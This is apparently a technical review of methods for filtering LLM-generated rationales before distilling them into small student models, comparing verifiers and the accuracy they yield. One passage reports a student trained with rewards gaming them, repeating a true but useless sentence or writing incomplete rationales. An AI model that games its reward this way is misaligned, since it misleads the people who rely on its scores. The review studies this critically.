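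Both experiments suggest that LLM explanations can reduce reliance on shortcuts about as well as crowdsourced ones, at least when a few good human examples guide the LLM. But both experiments only put the explanations in a prompt, and a student trained on thousands of them might behave differently. Neither experiment tested a small student with a current teacher.

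## How does a verifier decide which rationales to keep?

Verifiers differ mainly in the information they use to score a rationale. Some use only the final answer. Others estimate whether people would accept the rationale, whether it implies the answer, or whether each of its steps is correct. The filter then keeps the rationales that score above a threshold or rank highest.

Take the earlier question about what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, to which the correct answer is "blotter". Here are four invented rationales, each followed by that answer:

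| Kind | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Sound | A blotter holds absorbent paper, which soaks up wet ink. |
| Circular | People use a blotter to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen. |
| False | A blotter is a rubber bulb that sucks up wet ink. |
| Irrelevant | A fountain pen stores its ink in a reservoir. |

A good filter would keep only the sound one.

### Checking the answer

The answer check needs no training, but somebody has to supply the correct answers. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes this check for mathematics and code. The model is prompted to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program called Math-Verify extracts the answer and compares it with the known one. For code, another program runs the model's solution on a set of test cases. The answer check would keep all four blotter rationales because it checks only the final answer.

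The answer check is weakest when there are few possible answers. A teacher that guesses at random passes half the time on yes/no questions and a fifth of the time with five choices. A teacher biased towards one answer passes whenever that answer is correct. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, had LLMs judge whether claims were real or fake. The reasoning models they compared leaned towards "fake", so they would pass the answer check on most fake claims, whether or not their reasons were good.

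### Measuring what each step contributes

The rationales in that study typically had more than ten steps. To find out which steps mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how this changed the probability that a small model gave to the teacher's answer. The contribution of step l is

Δₗ = log P(answer | claim, all steps) − log P(answer | claim, all steps except l).

If the probability of a rationale's answer is 0.90 with every step and 0.60 without one of them, that step contributes log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. If removing the step raises the probability to 0.95, it contributes −0.05. In rationales with correct answers, 42.85% of steps had a negative contribution, and most contributions were close to zero. In rationales with wrong answers, 41.55% of steps lowered the probability of the wrong answer, so discarding these rationales also discards some useful reasoning.

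The team then built a filter that favours rationales with a high average contribution per step and few steps with a negative contribution. It also checks whether a few steps are enough to support the answer, and whether a step's line of argument appears in other rationales for the same claim. The filter runs after the answer check and needs no ratings of the rationales. Wang and colleagues used it to select about 200,000 of 948,000 rationales.

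A good step can have a low contribution if another step gives the same fact, because removing either one changes little. A step can also have a high contribution even if it is false or gives no reason. A step that states the answer will raise the answer's probability, so the circular blotter rationale would probably score well, as would the false one. The irrelevant rationale should score close to zero.

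### Predicting human votes

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter to predict which explanations people would accept. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each item, one by always choosing the most probable next word and four by random sampling. Three crowd workers then judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

All three accepted 46.3% of the best-guess explanations for commonsense questions and 31.5% of those for NLI. When all five explanations were considered, 79.5% of the commonsense items and 51.2% of the NLI items had at least one that all three accepted. GPT-3 could therefore often write an acceptable explanation even when its best guess wasn't acceptable.

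The filter was T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. It read the item, the correct answer and one explanation, and estimated the probability that the explanation was acceptable. The team collected about 19,000 votes on 6,200 explanations for each task. During training, an explanation counted as acceptable if at least two of the three workers accepted it. The test was stricter: the filter had to pick one explanation out of five, and the pick counted as a success only if all three had accepted it. These are the success rates in percent:

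| How the explanation was picked | Commonsense questions | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6 | 14.7 |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| Full filter | 59.9 | 38.7 |
| Perfect choice | 82.0 | 52.4 |

The figures for a perfect choice differ slightly from the 79.5% and 51.2% above, probably because the judgments came from different rounds of rating. The fairest baseline for the full filter is GPT-3's most probable explanation. The filter beat it by 7.9 points on commonsense questions, about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and a perfect choice, and by 6.7 points on NLI, about a third of the gap.

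A filter that reads only the explanation helps test how much the full filter relies on surface features. Without the question and answer, it has little basis for judging whether an explanation fits them. Yet it achieved more than half of the full filter's improvement over random selection, so features such as grammar probably predict much of what people accept. Many explanations repeat parts of the question and answer, however, so this isn't a pure test of style. The full filter did better, so it must also use the relation between the explanation and the question and answer. The full filter did almost as well on NLI judgments from a new group of workers (35.0%), which suggests that it hadn't just learned the original workers' preferences.

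### What do the votes reward?

Acceptability had a correlation of only 0.17 with factuality, which the workers' instructions help explain. Workers had to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed, and they couldn't see the other choices. For commonsense questions, they were also told to accept an explanation if part of it was good enough, even if the rest was nonsense, so they could accept one that contained a false statement. Workers rated factuality separately, before seeing the question, and they rated most explanations as true, so there was little variation in factuality to correlate with acceptability.

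The correlation of 0.05 between new information and acceptability is hard to interpret. The rating asked whether an explanation contained anything not stated in the question and answer, so an irrelevant fact could count as new. Workers also hardly agreed on this rating, scoring below 0.1 for four of the five sets of explanations on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy would correlate weakly with acceptability even if people valued new information.

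The filter picked more informative explanations. When its pick for a commonsense question differed from GPT-3's best-guess explanation, the average rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rating for supporting the answer rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while factuality fell from 0.8 to 0.7. Some of the gain in new information may have come from random sampling rather than the filter, because Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the filter's picks with GPT-3's best guesses, not with random picks.

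A filter trained on these votes therefore favors explanations that read well and seem to support the given answer, and only weakly favors true ones. In one NLI item, an officer stands beside a large structure, and the hypothesis is that an officer enjoys coffee in a shop. The filter chose an explanation that all three workers had accepted, even though it wrongly puts the officer in the structure and adds that this "is not the same as enjoying coffee in a shop".

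Researchers still use this filter. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove training explanations that scored below 0.3, a low threshold that excludes only those rated fairly clearly bad. The paper also found that a larger acceptability model agreed with human judgments better than three LLM-based measures did. That makes it a good measure of plausibility, but people can find a false explanation plausible.

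An LLM can replace the human voters. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threats, used an LLM judge to label rationales good or bad, checking for faults such as leakage, incoherence and unsupported reasoning. It then trained a small classifier on 32,000 rationales of each kind. All of them had correct answers, so the classifier could not use the answer's correctness to tell good rationales from bad.

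*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an even lighter classifier that uses a numerical summary of the text and seven structural features, such as its length and number of steps. It runs about 100 times faster than an LLM judge. However, length can correlate with good reasoning without improving it, so a verifier, like a student model, can learn shortcuts.

### Does the rationale imply the answer?

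An entailment verifier estimates whether the answer would follow if the rationale were true. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, used existing NLI models for this, so they needed no labelled rationales and no known answers. A template turns each rationale and answer into a premise and a hypothesis. The sound blotter rationale would become:

- **Premise:** Because a blotter holds absorbent paper, which soaks up wet ink.
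- **Hypothesis:** The answer of the question "What do people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen?" is blotter.

Three NLI models, all trained on MultiNLI, each estimate the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. A rationale's score is the average of the three estimates, and the filter keeps rationales that score above a threshold.

The template varies by task. When the task is to pick the more nonsensical of two sentences, a good rationale should contradict the chosen sentence, as "you can't drive a computer" contradicts "I drove my computer to the gas station". For NLI items, the template puts the original premise before the rationale, so if the premise already entails the hypothesis, the score can be high regardless of the rationale.

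Human ratings of plausibility generally rose with the score, most clearly for nonsensical sentences and offensive posts. For e-SNLI, ratings varied widely even among the top-scoring quarter of rationales. Chen and colleagues suggest that the NLI models had learned surface features from MultiNLI. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to treat word overlap as entailment, which would favour the circular blotter rationale because it shares most of its words with the hypothesis.

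Chen and colleagues used the filter to collect new training examples from questions without known answers. This works only if plausible rationales usually come with correct answers. When human raters found a rationale plausible, its answer was correct 96.8% of the time for nonsensical sentences, but only 77.2% for ECQA's commonsense questions. One ECQA question was where Danny stayed too long before a flight, given that it was an object made for humans to relax in. The model answered "couch", with the rationale that a couch is such an object, but the known answer was "bed". Checking the model's answer against the known one would remove this example, but only if the known answer were available.

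Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, trained a verifier specifically for this job. It reads a premise p and a hypothesis h, and a prompt asks whether the hypothesis is correct given the premise. The score is

s(p, h) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Training used pairs of hypotheses in which the premise supports h more strongly than h′. The loss is

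L = max(0, m − s(p, h) + s(p, h′)),

which is zero once the better-supported hypothesis leads by at least the margin m. (The paper prints the two scores with their signs reversed, which would train the opposite ranking.) This suits multiple-choice questions, where a wrong option may have some support but less than the right one.

The team tested the filter by sampling several chains of thought for each question, keeping the five highest-scoring ones and taking a majority vote on the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 6% across three multiple-choice datasets, but by only about 1.7% when ChatGPT wrote the chains. The test on ECQA rationales is less informative, because GPT-4, the trained verifier and human raters all got an F1 score of 0.48.

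Sanyal and colleagues note that their filter removes inconsistent rationales, not false ones. An entailment verifier assumes the premise is true, so the false blotter rationale would pass. The circular one would pass too, since any statement entails itself. The irrelevant one should fail, although an LLM might still answer "Yes" based on what it learned about blotters in training. The premise also has to leave out the teacher's closing statement of the answer, or nearly every rationale would pass.

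### Writing a critique

A verifier that gives a whole solution one score can miss a single bad step. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix and gets 20% off two other services that cost $10 each. The solution treats $10 as the combined price of those two services, so it counts $8 for them instead of $16 and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A classifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions scored this solution 0.999.

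Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier to critique an answer and then judge whether it is correct with a "Yes" or "No". The answer's score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques. In this example, the critique identified the wrong price, and the score was 0.0015.

The answer check would also have caught this mistake, so critiques are most useful when the correct answer is unknown or a mistake doesn't change the final answer. But the training labels depend on whether a solution is correct overall, so the verifier gets little direct practice at finding bad reasons behind a right answer. An LLM wrote the training critiques, and the team kept those with the right verdict. Since a guess has a 50% chance of passing that filter, they also gave the LLM a reference solution to help it find the actual mistake.

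### Judging each step

A step verifier gives every step its own score, so its training data has to show which steps are wrong. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, made such data for rationales about patients' medical risks, such as the risk of dying within a year. They started with rationales written by an LLM, labelled every step correct, and had GPT-4o-mini corrupt between three and seven steps in each of 30 copies. There were five kinds of corruption:

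- adding a clinical claim that is not in the patient's record
- changing a number, date or other detail
- replacing a specific claim with a vague or speculative one
- changing how much a piece of evidence is supposed to have affected the prediction
- citing the wrong document

The verifier, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reads evidence from the patient's record and then the rationale. After each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct. The rationale's score is the product of these probabilities, so longer rationales tend to score lower. For example, ten steps at 0.96 each give 0.66, and twenty give 0.44.

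The verifier was very good at spotting the artificial errors. It scored the original rationale above its corrupted copy in 98.8% of pairs. To test it on ordinary mistakes, Li and colleagues had a larger Llama model write ten rationales for each of 300 patients, ranked them by the verifier's score, and had an LLM judge check whether the reasoning followed from the quoted evidence:

| Verifier's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
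|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge (%) | 56.67 | 60.33 | 56.67 | 50.67 | 52.00 | 54.67 | 54.33 | 53.00 | 49.00 | 42.33 |

The lowest-ranked rationales were clearly worse than the rest, but the order of the others had little to do with their quality. Keeping only the top-ranked rationale would raise the pass rate to 56.7%, from an average of 53.0% for all ten. The verifier evidently learned to recognize the artificial errors much better than the mistakes LLMs make on their own. Labelling every original step as correct may have contributed to this gap, because any mistakes in those steps became examples of good reasoning.

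The test may also underestimate the verifier, because the judge didn't have the patient's record and couldn't confirm that a quotation was invented or a citation was wrong. Li and colleagues designed the verifier to flag steps for clinicians, but its scores could also be used to select training data.

### Which of the four rationales would each filter keep?

These are the results to expect from the way each filter works, not the results of an experiment:

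| Filter | Sound | Circular | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Step contributions | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| Classifier trained on human votes | Keep | Uncertain | Uncertain | Reject |
| Classifier trained on an LLM judge's labels | Keep | Probably reject | Uncertain | Reject |
| Entailment verifier | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| Written critique of the answer | Keep | Probably keep | Uncertain | Uncertain |
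| Step verifier | Keep | Probably keep | Reject, if it has the facts | Uncertain |

Several filters may fail to reject the false rationale because doing so requires knowing what a blotter is. A crowd worker who had never seen one might believe the claim about the rubber bulb. A step verifier that looks only for false steps would keep the irrelevant rationale, because its only step, that fountain pens store ink in a reservoir, is true.

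Using an entailment verifier and a step verifier together would remove more bad rationales than either alone, because the entailment verifier catches the irrelevant one and the step verifier can catch the false one. The circular rationale could still pass both, because it is true and implies the answer. To reject it, a filter has to check whether the rationale adds anything to the question and answer, and the workers in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study hardly agreed when they rated this.

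## Does training on filtered rationales give a better small model?

Small models usually become more accurate when they train on filtered rationales, though a strict filter can do worse than a simple answer check. Some evidence suggests that the rationales they write also improve. None of the experiments below directly tests whether filtering makes the models rely less on shortcuts.

Filtering changes both which rationales the student sees and how many, so the fairest comparison is between a filtered set and a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered set. Many experiments instead compare a small filtered set with a larger unfiltered one. If the student trained on the smaller set does better, filtering was worthwhile, but randomly removing rationales might also have helped.

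### Do rationales with wrong answers hurt?

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Co-PatcheR*, trained 14-billion-parameter models to fix bugs in real programs, using chains of thought from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One model's job included finding the files and lines responsible for a bug. The team trained one version of it on 2,000 examples that had passed an answer check and another on 2,000 unfiltered examples. The version trained on filtered examples was substantially better at finding both files and lines, though part of the gain may have come from the filter also removing very long chains. Filtering also helped with writing patches and tests, but the paper states that the amounts of data were equal only for finding bugs.

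Tang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where they report that the developers of two reasoning models, s1 and Sky-T1, found solutions with wrong answers still useful for training. They argue that a model has already seen so much mathematics before this training that it mainly needs to learn how to structure a long chain of thought. Software repair is less familiar, so the model also needs correct content. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it.

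Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, found that a few rationales with wrong answers can help if the student still learns the right answer. Their method, MoRSD, keeps such a rationale if it makes the known answer easier for the student to predict. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a student with 250 million parameters:

| Rationales | Answers used in training | SVAMP | StrategyQA | Date Understanding | Shuffled Objects |
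|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Known answers | 13.2 | 64.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| MoRSD's selection | Known answers | 13.7 | 65.7 | 86.5 | 99.6 |
| MoRSD's selection | Teacher's answers | 10.2 | 61.7 | 82.0 | 96.1 |

Keeping some wrong-answer rationales raised scores by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, which could be noise. Training on the teacher's own answers, including the wrong ones, lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.5 points. In this experiment, wrong answers did more harm than flawed reasoning. However, a student that learns to write a rationale for one answer and then give another also learns that its answers needn't follow from its rationales, which SCOTT was designed to prevent.

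### Does it help to check more than the answer?

In one experiment, checking every step worked much better than checking only the final verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained small models to verify solutions to mathematics problems. The student, ThinkPRM, writes a chain of thought that judges each step of a solution correct or incorrect. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the training chains about solutions whose steps people had already labelled.

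The team filtered these chains in two ways. The outcome filter kept the 128,000 chains whose verdict on the last step matched whether the solution's final answer was right. The step filter kept only the 65,000 chains whose verdicts all matched the human labels. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used the two verifiers to guide a Llama model through competition problems. The verifier trained on the step-filtered chains led to substantially more correct solutions.

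The two verifiers were trained on unequal amounts of data, but the better one had about half as much, so its advantage can't come from quantity. It probably did better because fewer chains pass the step filter by luck. A guess has an even chance of passing the outcome filter, whereas each chain in the smaller training set had to match about eight labels. However, this student judges solutions instead of answering questions, and the step filter depends on expensive human labels.

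MoRSD uses a cheaper check that needs only the student and the known answer. For a question q, answer a and rationale r, Yan and colleagues define rationale difficulty as

RD = PPL(a | q, r) / PPL(a | q),

where PPL is the student's perplexity, which is lower when it finds the text more predictable. If the answer has a perplexity of 20 without the rationale and 5 with it, RD is 0.25. After removing near-duplicates, MoRSD keeps the three rationales with the lowest RD for each question.

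The team compared this with training on the full set, using four student sizes and eight tasks. The selected set gave higher accuracy in 29 of the 32 combinations, tied in two and did worse in one. For example, on the arithmetic problems in MultiArith, a student with 780 million parameters scored 20.0% with the full set and 25.0% with the selected set. The largest gain is less convincing. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, the student with 3 billion parameters scored 43.1% with the full set and 100% with the selected set. But the 780-million-parameter student scored 89.3% with the full set, which suggests something went wrong in the larger student's full-set training run.

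Low RD also doesn't guarantee a sound rationale. The paper illustrates the method with a problem that asks how many bales of hay Tim added to a barn that held 28 before and holds 54 now. The answer is 26. The rationale with the lowest RD in the illustration ends, "There are now 26 bales of hay in the barn." That is false, but it contains the number the student has to predict.

Filtering explanations for plausibility did little to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, to give a label and an explanation. The training examples came from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. The researchers trained about 700 models on up to 128 examples per label and tested them on 19 datasets unlike the training data: nine for NLI, six for fact-checking and four for detecting false statements in summaries.

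Some models trained on examples chosen to be varied or difficult. Others trained on the same number of examples, chosen in the same way but only from those that passed the acceptability filter described earlier. The filter had only a slight effect on label accuracy. No selection method was consistently best, and random selection often did about as well as the others. The choice of dataset, e-SNLI or e-FEVER, mattered more.

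### Keeping only necessary and sufficient rationales

In their misinformation study, Wang and colleagues compare their filter with both a larger training set and sets of about the same size. They measure a step's contribution by removing the step and checking how the probability of the rationale's answer changes.

A step is redundant if removing it barely changes the answer's probability. The team used a stricter definition for the figure of about 43%, counting only steps whose removal made the answer more probable. The share was much higher for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In nearly half of its rationales, almost every step met this stricter definition. Reasoning models check many details and tend to call a claim fake if any detail looks suspicious.

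A rationale is sufficient if a few of its steps support the answer as well as the whole does. Only 2.8% of the rationales with correct answers met this standard with two steps, and 12.9% with four or fewer. The test is very strict because its formula requires the chosen steps to give the answer a slightly higher probability than the full rationale does.

The filter turns these ideas into a score. Its necessity part is

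necessity = max(0, average contribution) × (1 − share of steps with negative contributions).

Take a rationale with four steps that contribute 0.41, 0.10, 0 and −0.05. The average is 0.115 and one step in four is negative, so the necessity score is 0.115 × 0.75 = 0.086. The filter then finds the three steps with the highest contributions and computes

sufficiency = log P(answer | three best steps) − log P(answer | all steps).

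The score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). Despite the name, higher sufficiency lowers the score, which is meant to penalise rationales padded with steps they don't need. If a rationale's three best steps give the answer the same probability as the full rationale, sufficiency is 0 and the score equals necessity. If they give it 0.6 and the full rationale gives it 0.9, sufficiency is −0.41 and the score is 41% higher than necessity.

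The filter also compares the rationales that different teachers wrote for the same claim. A program groups their steps by the angle they take, such as whether the source is reliable. Each angle gets the value

−(1/K) Σ log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

where K is the number of rationales for the claim, Δ is the angle's contribution to a rationale, and the sum covers the rationales that use the angle. A rationale's score is the total for all its angles. Wang and colleagues intend this to favour useful angles that several teachers share. But every term is negative, so as printed, the formula lowers an angle's value each time another teacher uses it and lowers a rationale's total with every angle it covers. Unless the code differs from the paper, this part favours rationales that cover few angles.

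Three Qwen models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, each wrote a rationale for 316,000 claims. The answer check left 598,000 of these, from which the filter chose 200,000. The table gives accuracy in percent for a student with 4 billion parameters on four collections of news and social media claims that were not in the training data:

| Training set | Examples | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo | Average |
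|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 316,000 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 65.1 | 58.3 |
| Answer check, all three teachers | 598,000 | 63.9 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Answer check, Qwen3-32B | 202,000 | 64.8 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Answer check, Qwen3-Next-80B | 197,000 | 65.6 | 80.6 | 88.2 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| Answer check, Qwen3-235B | 200,000 | 64.6 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| Necessity and sufficiency filter | 200,000 | 68.0 | 87.1 | 92.3 | 85.0 | 83.1 |

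The filtered set beat the full answer-checked set by 7.3 points on average, with a third of the data. But the sets from single teachers also beat the full set, by up to 3.0 points, without further filtering. Some of the 7.3 points may therefore come from having less data or a less mixed set. The filtered set's 4.3-point gain over the best single-teacher set is a better estimate of what the filter adds. For a student with 1.5 billion parameters, that gain was 2.8 points.

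A random sample of 200,000 rationales from all three teachers would have been a better control, because the filtered set also draws on all three. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of the filter's choices from that of combining teachers in a smaller set. Still, the filtered set gave the highest accuracy on all four tests for both students, which is good evidence that an answer check alone can be improved on.

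### What does filtering cost?

The first drawback of filtering is that it leaves less training data, which matters most when the student could still learn from more examples. Khalifa and colleagues first trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 filtered chains, and its performance clearly improved when they used 65,000. But Tang and colleagues found that their bug-finding model stopped improving after about 2,000 examples, so a filter could have discarded more than half of 5,000 without doing much harm.

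A strict filter can cost more than it gains. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multireward Distillation*, started by training T5-Large on GPT-3's rationales, keeping only those with correct answers. The student then repeatedly wrote new rationales for its own further training. One version used only the answer check on these. A stricter version also required minimum scores for plausibility, lack of repetition, and how much the rationale helped another model reach the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. MaRio is the team's own method, which discards nothing for low quality:

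| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | NumerSense | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's rationales only | 57.6 | 77.0 | 63.7 | 46.2 | 58.6 |
| Answer check | 61.6 | 79.5 | 65.9 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
| Stricter filter | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.6 | 46.7 | 57.0 |
| MaRio | 65.1 | 79.9 | 66.1 | 55.3 | 60.2 |

The stricter filter gave lower accuracy than the answer check on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 9.2 points. It also didn't reliably make the student's rationales more plausible, as their automatic plausibility scores rose on three datasets and fell on two. The comparison didn't control for the amount of training data, which the stricter filter's extra requirements can only reduce. The paper doesn't identify a cause, but less data and less variety are both likely explanations.

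MaRio avoids this loss by training the student on good and bad rationales alike and labelling each one by quality. A program sorts the rationales into groups by score and puts the group's marker in front of each one, so the student learns which marker goes with which quality. When the student answers new questions, the researchers give it the marker for the best group. There are separate markers for plausibility, lack of repetition, support for the correct answer, and the correctness of the student's own answer. MaRio has two versions, one that introduces all the markers at once and one that adds them in stages, and the figures above are for the better version on each dataset.

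A student trained with rewards can learn to score well without writing better rationales. When Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual correctness, as judged by another language model, their student answered a question about whether snow leopards can swim by writing "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, which is true but useless. When they also rewarded varied wording, the student began to write incomplete rationales.

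Another drawback is that filtering removes more rationales for hard questions than for easy ones. Suppose a teacher writes five rationales for each question. If it gets a question right 90% of the time, the answer check keeps 4.5 rationales on average. If it gets a question right 10% of the time, the check keeps 0.5 on average, and there is a 59% chance that the question disappears from the training set. The rationales kept for hard questions are also more likely to have reached the right answer by luck. None of these studies measures how much these effects lower a student's accuracy.

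One way to keep hard questions in the training set is to show the teacher the correct answer before it writes a rationale. Tang and colleagues tried this and found that the teacher sometimes invented parts of the program to justify the known fix. They looked at ten bugs that their model could fix before training on these rationales but not afterwards. The trained model failed on six of them because it used names that didn't exist in the program.

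Filtering can also reduce variety, because the highest-scoring rationales for a question may all make the same point in similar words. To limit this, MoRSD removes rationales that share too many three-word sequences. When Yan and colleagues left out this step, their smallest student's accuracy fell by 14.7 points on tracking shuffled objects and 7.8 points on MultiArith, but stayed the same on three of the seven tasks. Variety seems to matter more for some tasks than others, although leaving out the step may also have changed the amount of data.

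### Do the student's own rationales get better?

A student can become more accurate without writing better rationales, so the two need separate tests. Yang and colleagues had people judge whether each explanation justified the correct label, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 120 explanations from each of 13 models, all for items the model had labelled correctly. The table compares T5 models trained on equal amounts of data, and the last column gives an automatic acceptability score averaged over all 19 test datasets:

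| Training data | Selection | Human rating | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 64 per label | Varied examples | 0.621 | 0.259 |
| e-SNLI, 64 per label | Acceptability filter, then varied examples | 0.679 | 0.281 |
| e-FEVER, 128 per label | Random | 0.623 | 0.206 |
| e-FEVER, 128 per label | Varied examples | 0.589 | 0.201 |
| e-FEVER, 128 per label | Acceptability filter, then varied examples | 0.611 | 0.256 |

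The filter raised the human rating in both direct comparisons, but on e-FEVER, unfiltered random examples scored slightly higher still. With 120 explanations per model, differences of two or three hundredths are probably noise.

The automatic scores improved more consistently. However, the program that produced them is a larger version of the filter, so it might be biased toward the kind of explanation the filter selects. To check this, the team filtered the training data for one OLMo model with an unrelated scoring program instead. The model's automatic score hardly changed (0.303, compared with 0.307), which suggests that any such bias is small.

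The results for MaRio show more clearly that students with similar accuracy can differ in the quality of their rationales. On OpenBookQA, the students trained with MaRio and with the answer check had almost the same accuracy. But people who compared their rationales preferred only the MaRio student's for 69.7% of questions and only the other student's for 22.9%. The automatic scores for plausibility and for supporting the correct answer were nearly identical, so they did not reflect this difference. The human preferences measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

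To evaluate the necessity and sufficiency filter, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate the student's rationales on how misleading, informative and readable they were. The student scored about as well as Qwen3-32B, one of its teachers. But the comparison didn't include a student trained on unfiltered rationales, so it doesn't show that the filter helped. It also used one of the three teachers as the judge.

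The paper's sample of the student model's output contains a clear error. The student correctly labels an article on coral bleaching as real, but its explanation matches the quotations to statements made during the 2016–2017 bleaching. The article describes a later event and mentions 2017 as the year of an earlier record.

### Does filtering reduce reliance on shortcuts?

None of these studies reports a direct test. A direct test would require training students on filtered and unfiltered sets of the same size, both containing a known shortcut, and testing them on examples where the shortcut fails.

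Yang and colleagues come closest, because their 19 test datasets include HANS, where word overlap is misleading. But their comparison of selection methods averages all 19 datasets, so it doesn't show what filtering did on HANS. The training source had a large effect on HANS scores. Two OLMo models, each trained on 128 filtered examples per label, had F1 scores of 51.7 with e-SNLI and 65.9 with e-FEVER. The e-SNLI explanations had a much higher average acceptability score (0.671 vs. 0.394), so higher acceptability didn't coincide with more resistance to this shortcut. The two training datasets also differ in other ways, such as text length.

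In the misinformation experiments, the student trained on labels alone scored 40.5% on PolitiFact++, where always answering "real" would score 66.7%. It may have learned cues from the training collections that don't work on new ones, and training on rationales may have prevented this in other students. The student trained on filtered rationales did best on the new collections, but this could be due to better general ability, less reliance on shortcuts, or both.

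Filtering could even strengthen a shortcut. As an invented example, suppose a cue matches the label in 900 of 1,000 training examples, and the teacher relies on the cue. If the teacher answers 95% of those 900 correctly but only half of the other 100, the answer check keeps 855 examples that support the cue and 50 that contradict it. This raises the share of examples in which the cue matches the label from 90% to 94.5%. In Ludan and colleagues' experiments with weaker cues, losing the last few counterexamples lowered accuracy sharply, even for the model trained with explanations.

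## Which flawed rationales does a verifier let through?

Verifiers often let through rationales that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and rationales that give away the answer without supplying a reason for it (label leakage). Bad reasoning gets through most often when the teacher is weak and there are few possible answers. Leakage gets through when a verifier scores a rationale by how well it predicts the answer, because a rationale that simply states the answer predicts it at least as well as any other.

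### How often does bad reasoning reach the right answer?

*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) measured how often correct answers came with valid rationales. It tested Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on the yes/no questions in StrategyQA. GPT-4 judged a rationale valid if it was factually correct and logically coherent, using facts supplied with the dataset. The model got 59% of the answers right, but only 19% of those correct answers came with a valid rationale. One question was whether US Supreme Court justices have longer terms than most senators. They do, because justices serve for life, but the model wrote that their terms are nine months, "which is longer than the 6-year term of a senator".

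The researchers instructed GPT-4 to reject a rationale when in doubt, which could make the 19% too low. But when they read 100 of the rejected rationales, they found faults in 97. Most had logical errors, such as irrelevant facts or conclusions that didn't follow.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then miscalculates 80 × 0.2 as 12, which happens to be the right answer. LLM judges scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a rationale counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. With this cutoff, a single wrong step makes a four-step rationale flawed (0.75) but not a ten-step one (0.9), even if the conclusion depends on that step.

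*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of rationales with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. A verifier that checks only the final answer would therefore keep about half of them. In some, the model used information from its training instead of the text, and that information happened to be correct. In others, it made a mistake and later corrected it.

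Frontier models make far fewer such mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only two of those lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the model had repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or reached a result that the error didn't affect. One of the two bad arguments was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls.

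The 19% and the 16% are not directly comparable. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims, while GPT-4 also rejected unsupported ones. A model also can't easily guess the exact answer to a physics problem. Still, the gap is so large that using a better teacher probably removes more bad reasoning than most filters could.

### Can a verifier learn to prefer sound reasoning?

Researchers often train a verifier on solutions labelled good or bad by their final answers alone. If most of the "good" solutions have bad rationales, the verifier learns to accept bad rationales. Kawabata and Sugawara tested this by training three Llama-2 verifiers on equal amounts of data. For the first, the "good" examples were wrong solutions with the correct answer pasted on the end. For the second, they were the usual solutions with correct answers, and for the third, only those that GPT-4 also judged valid.

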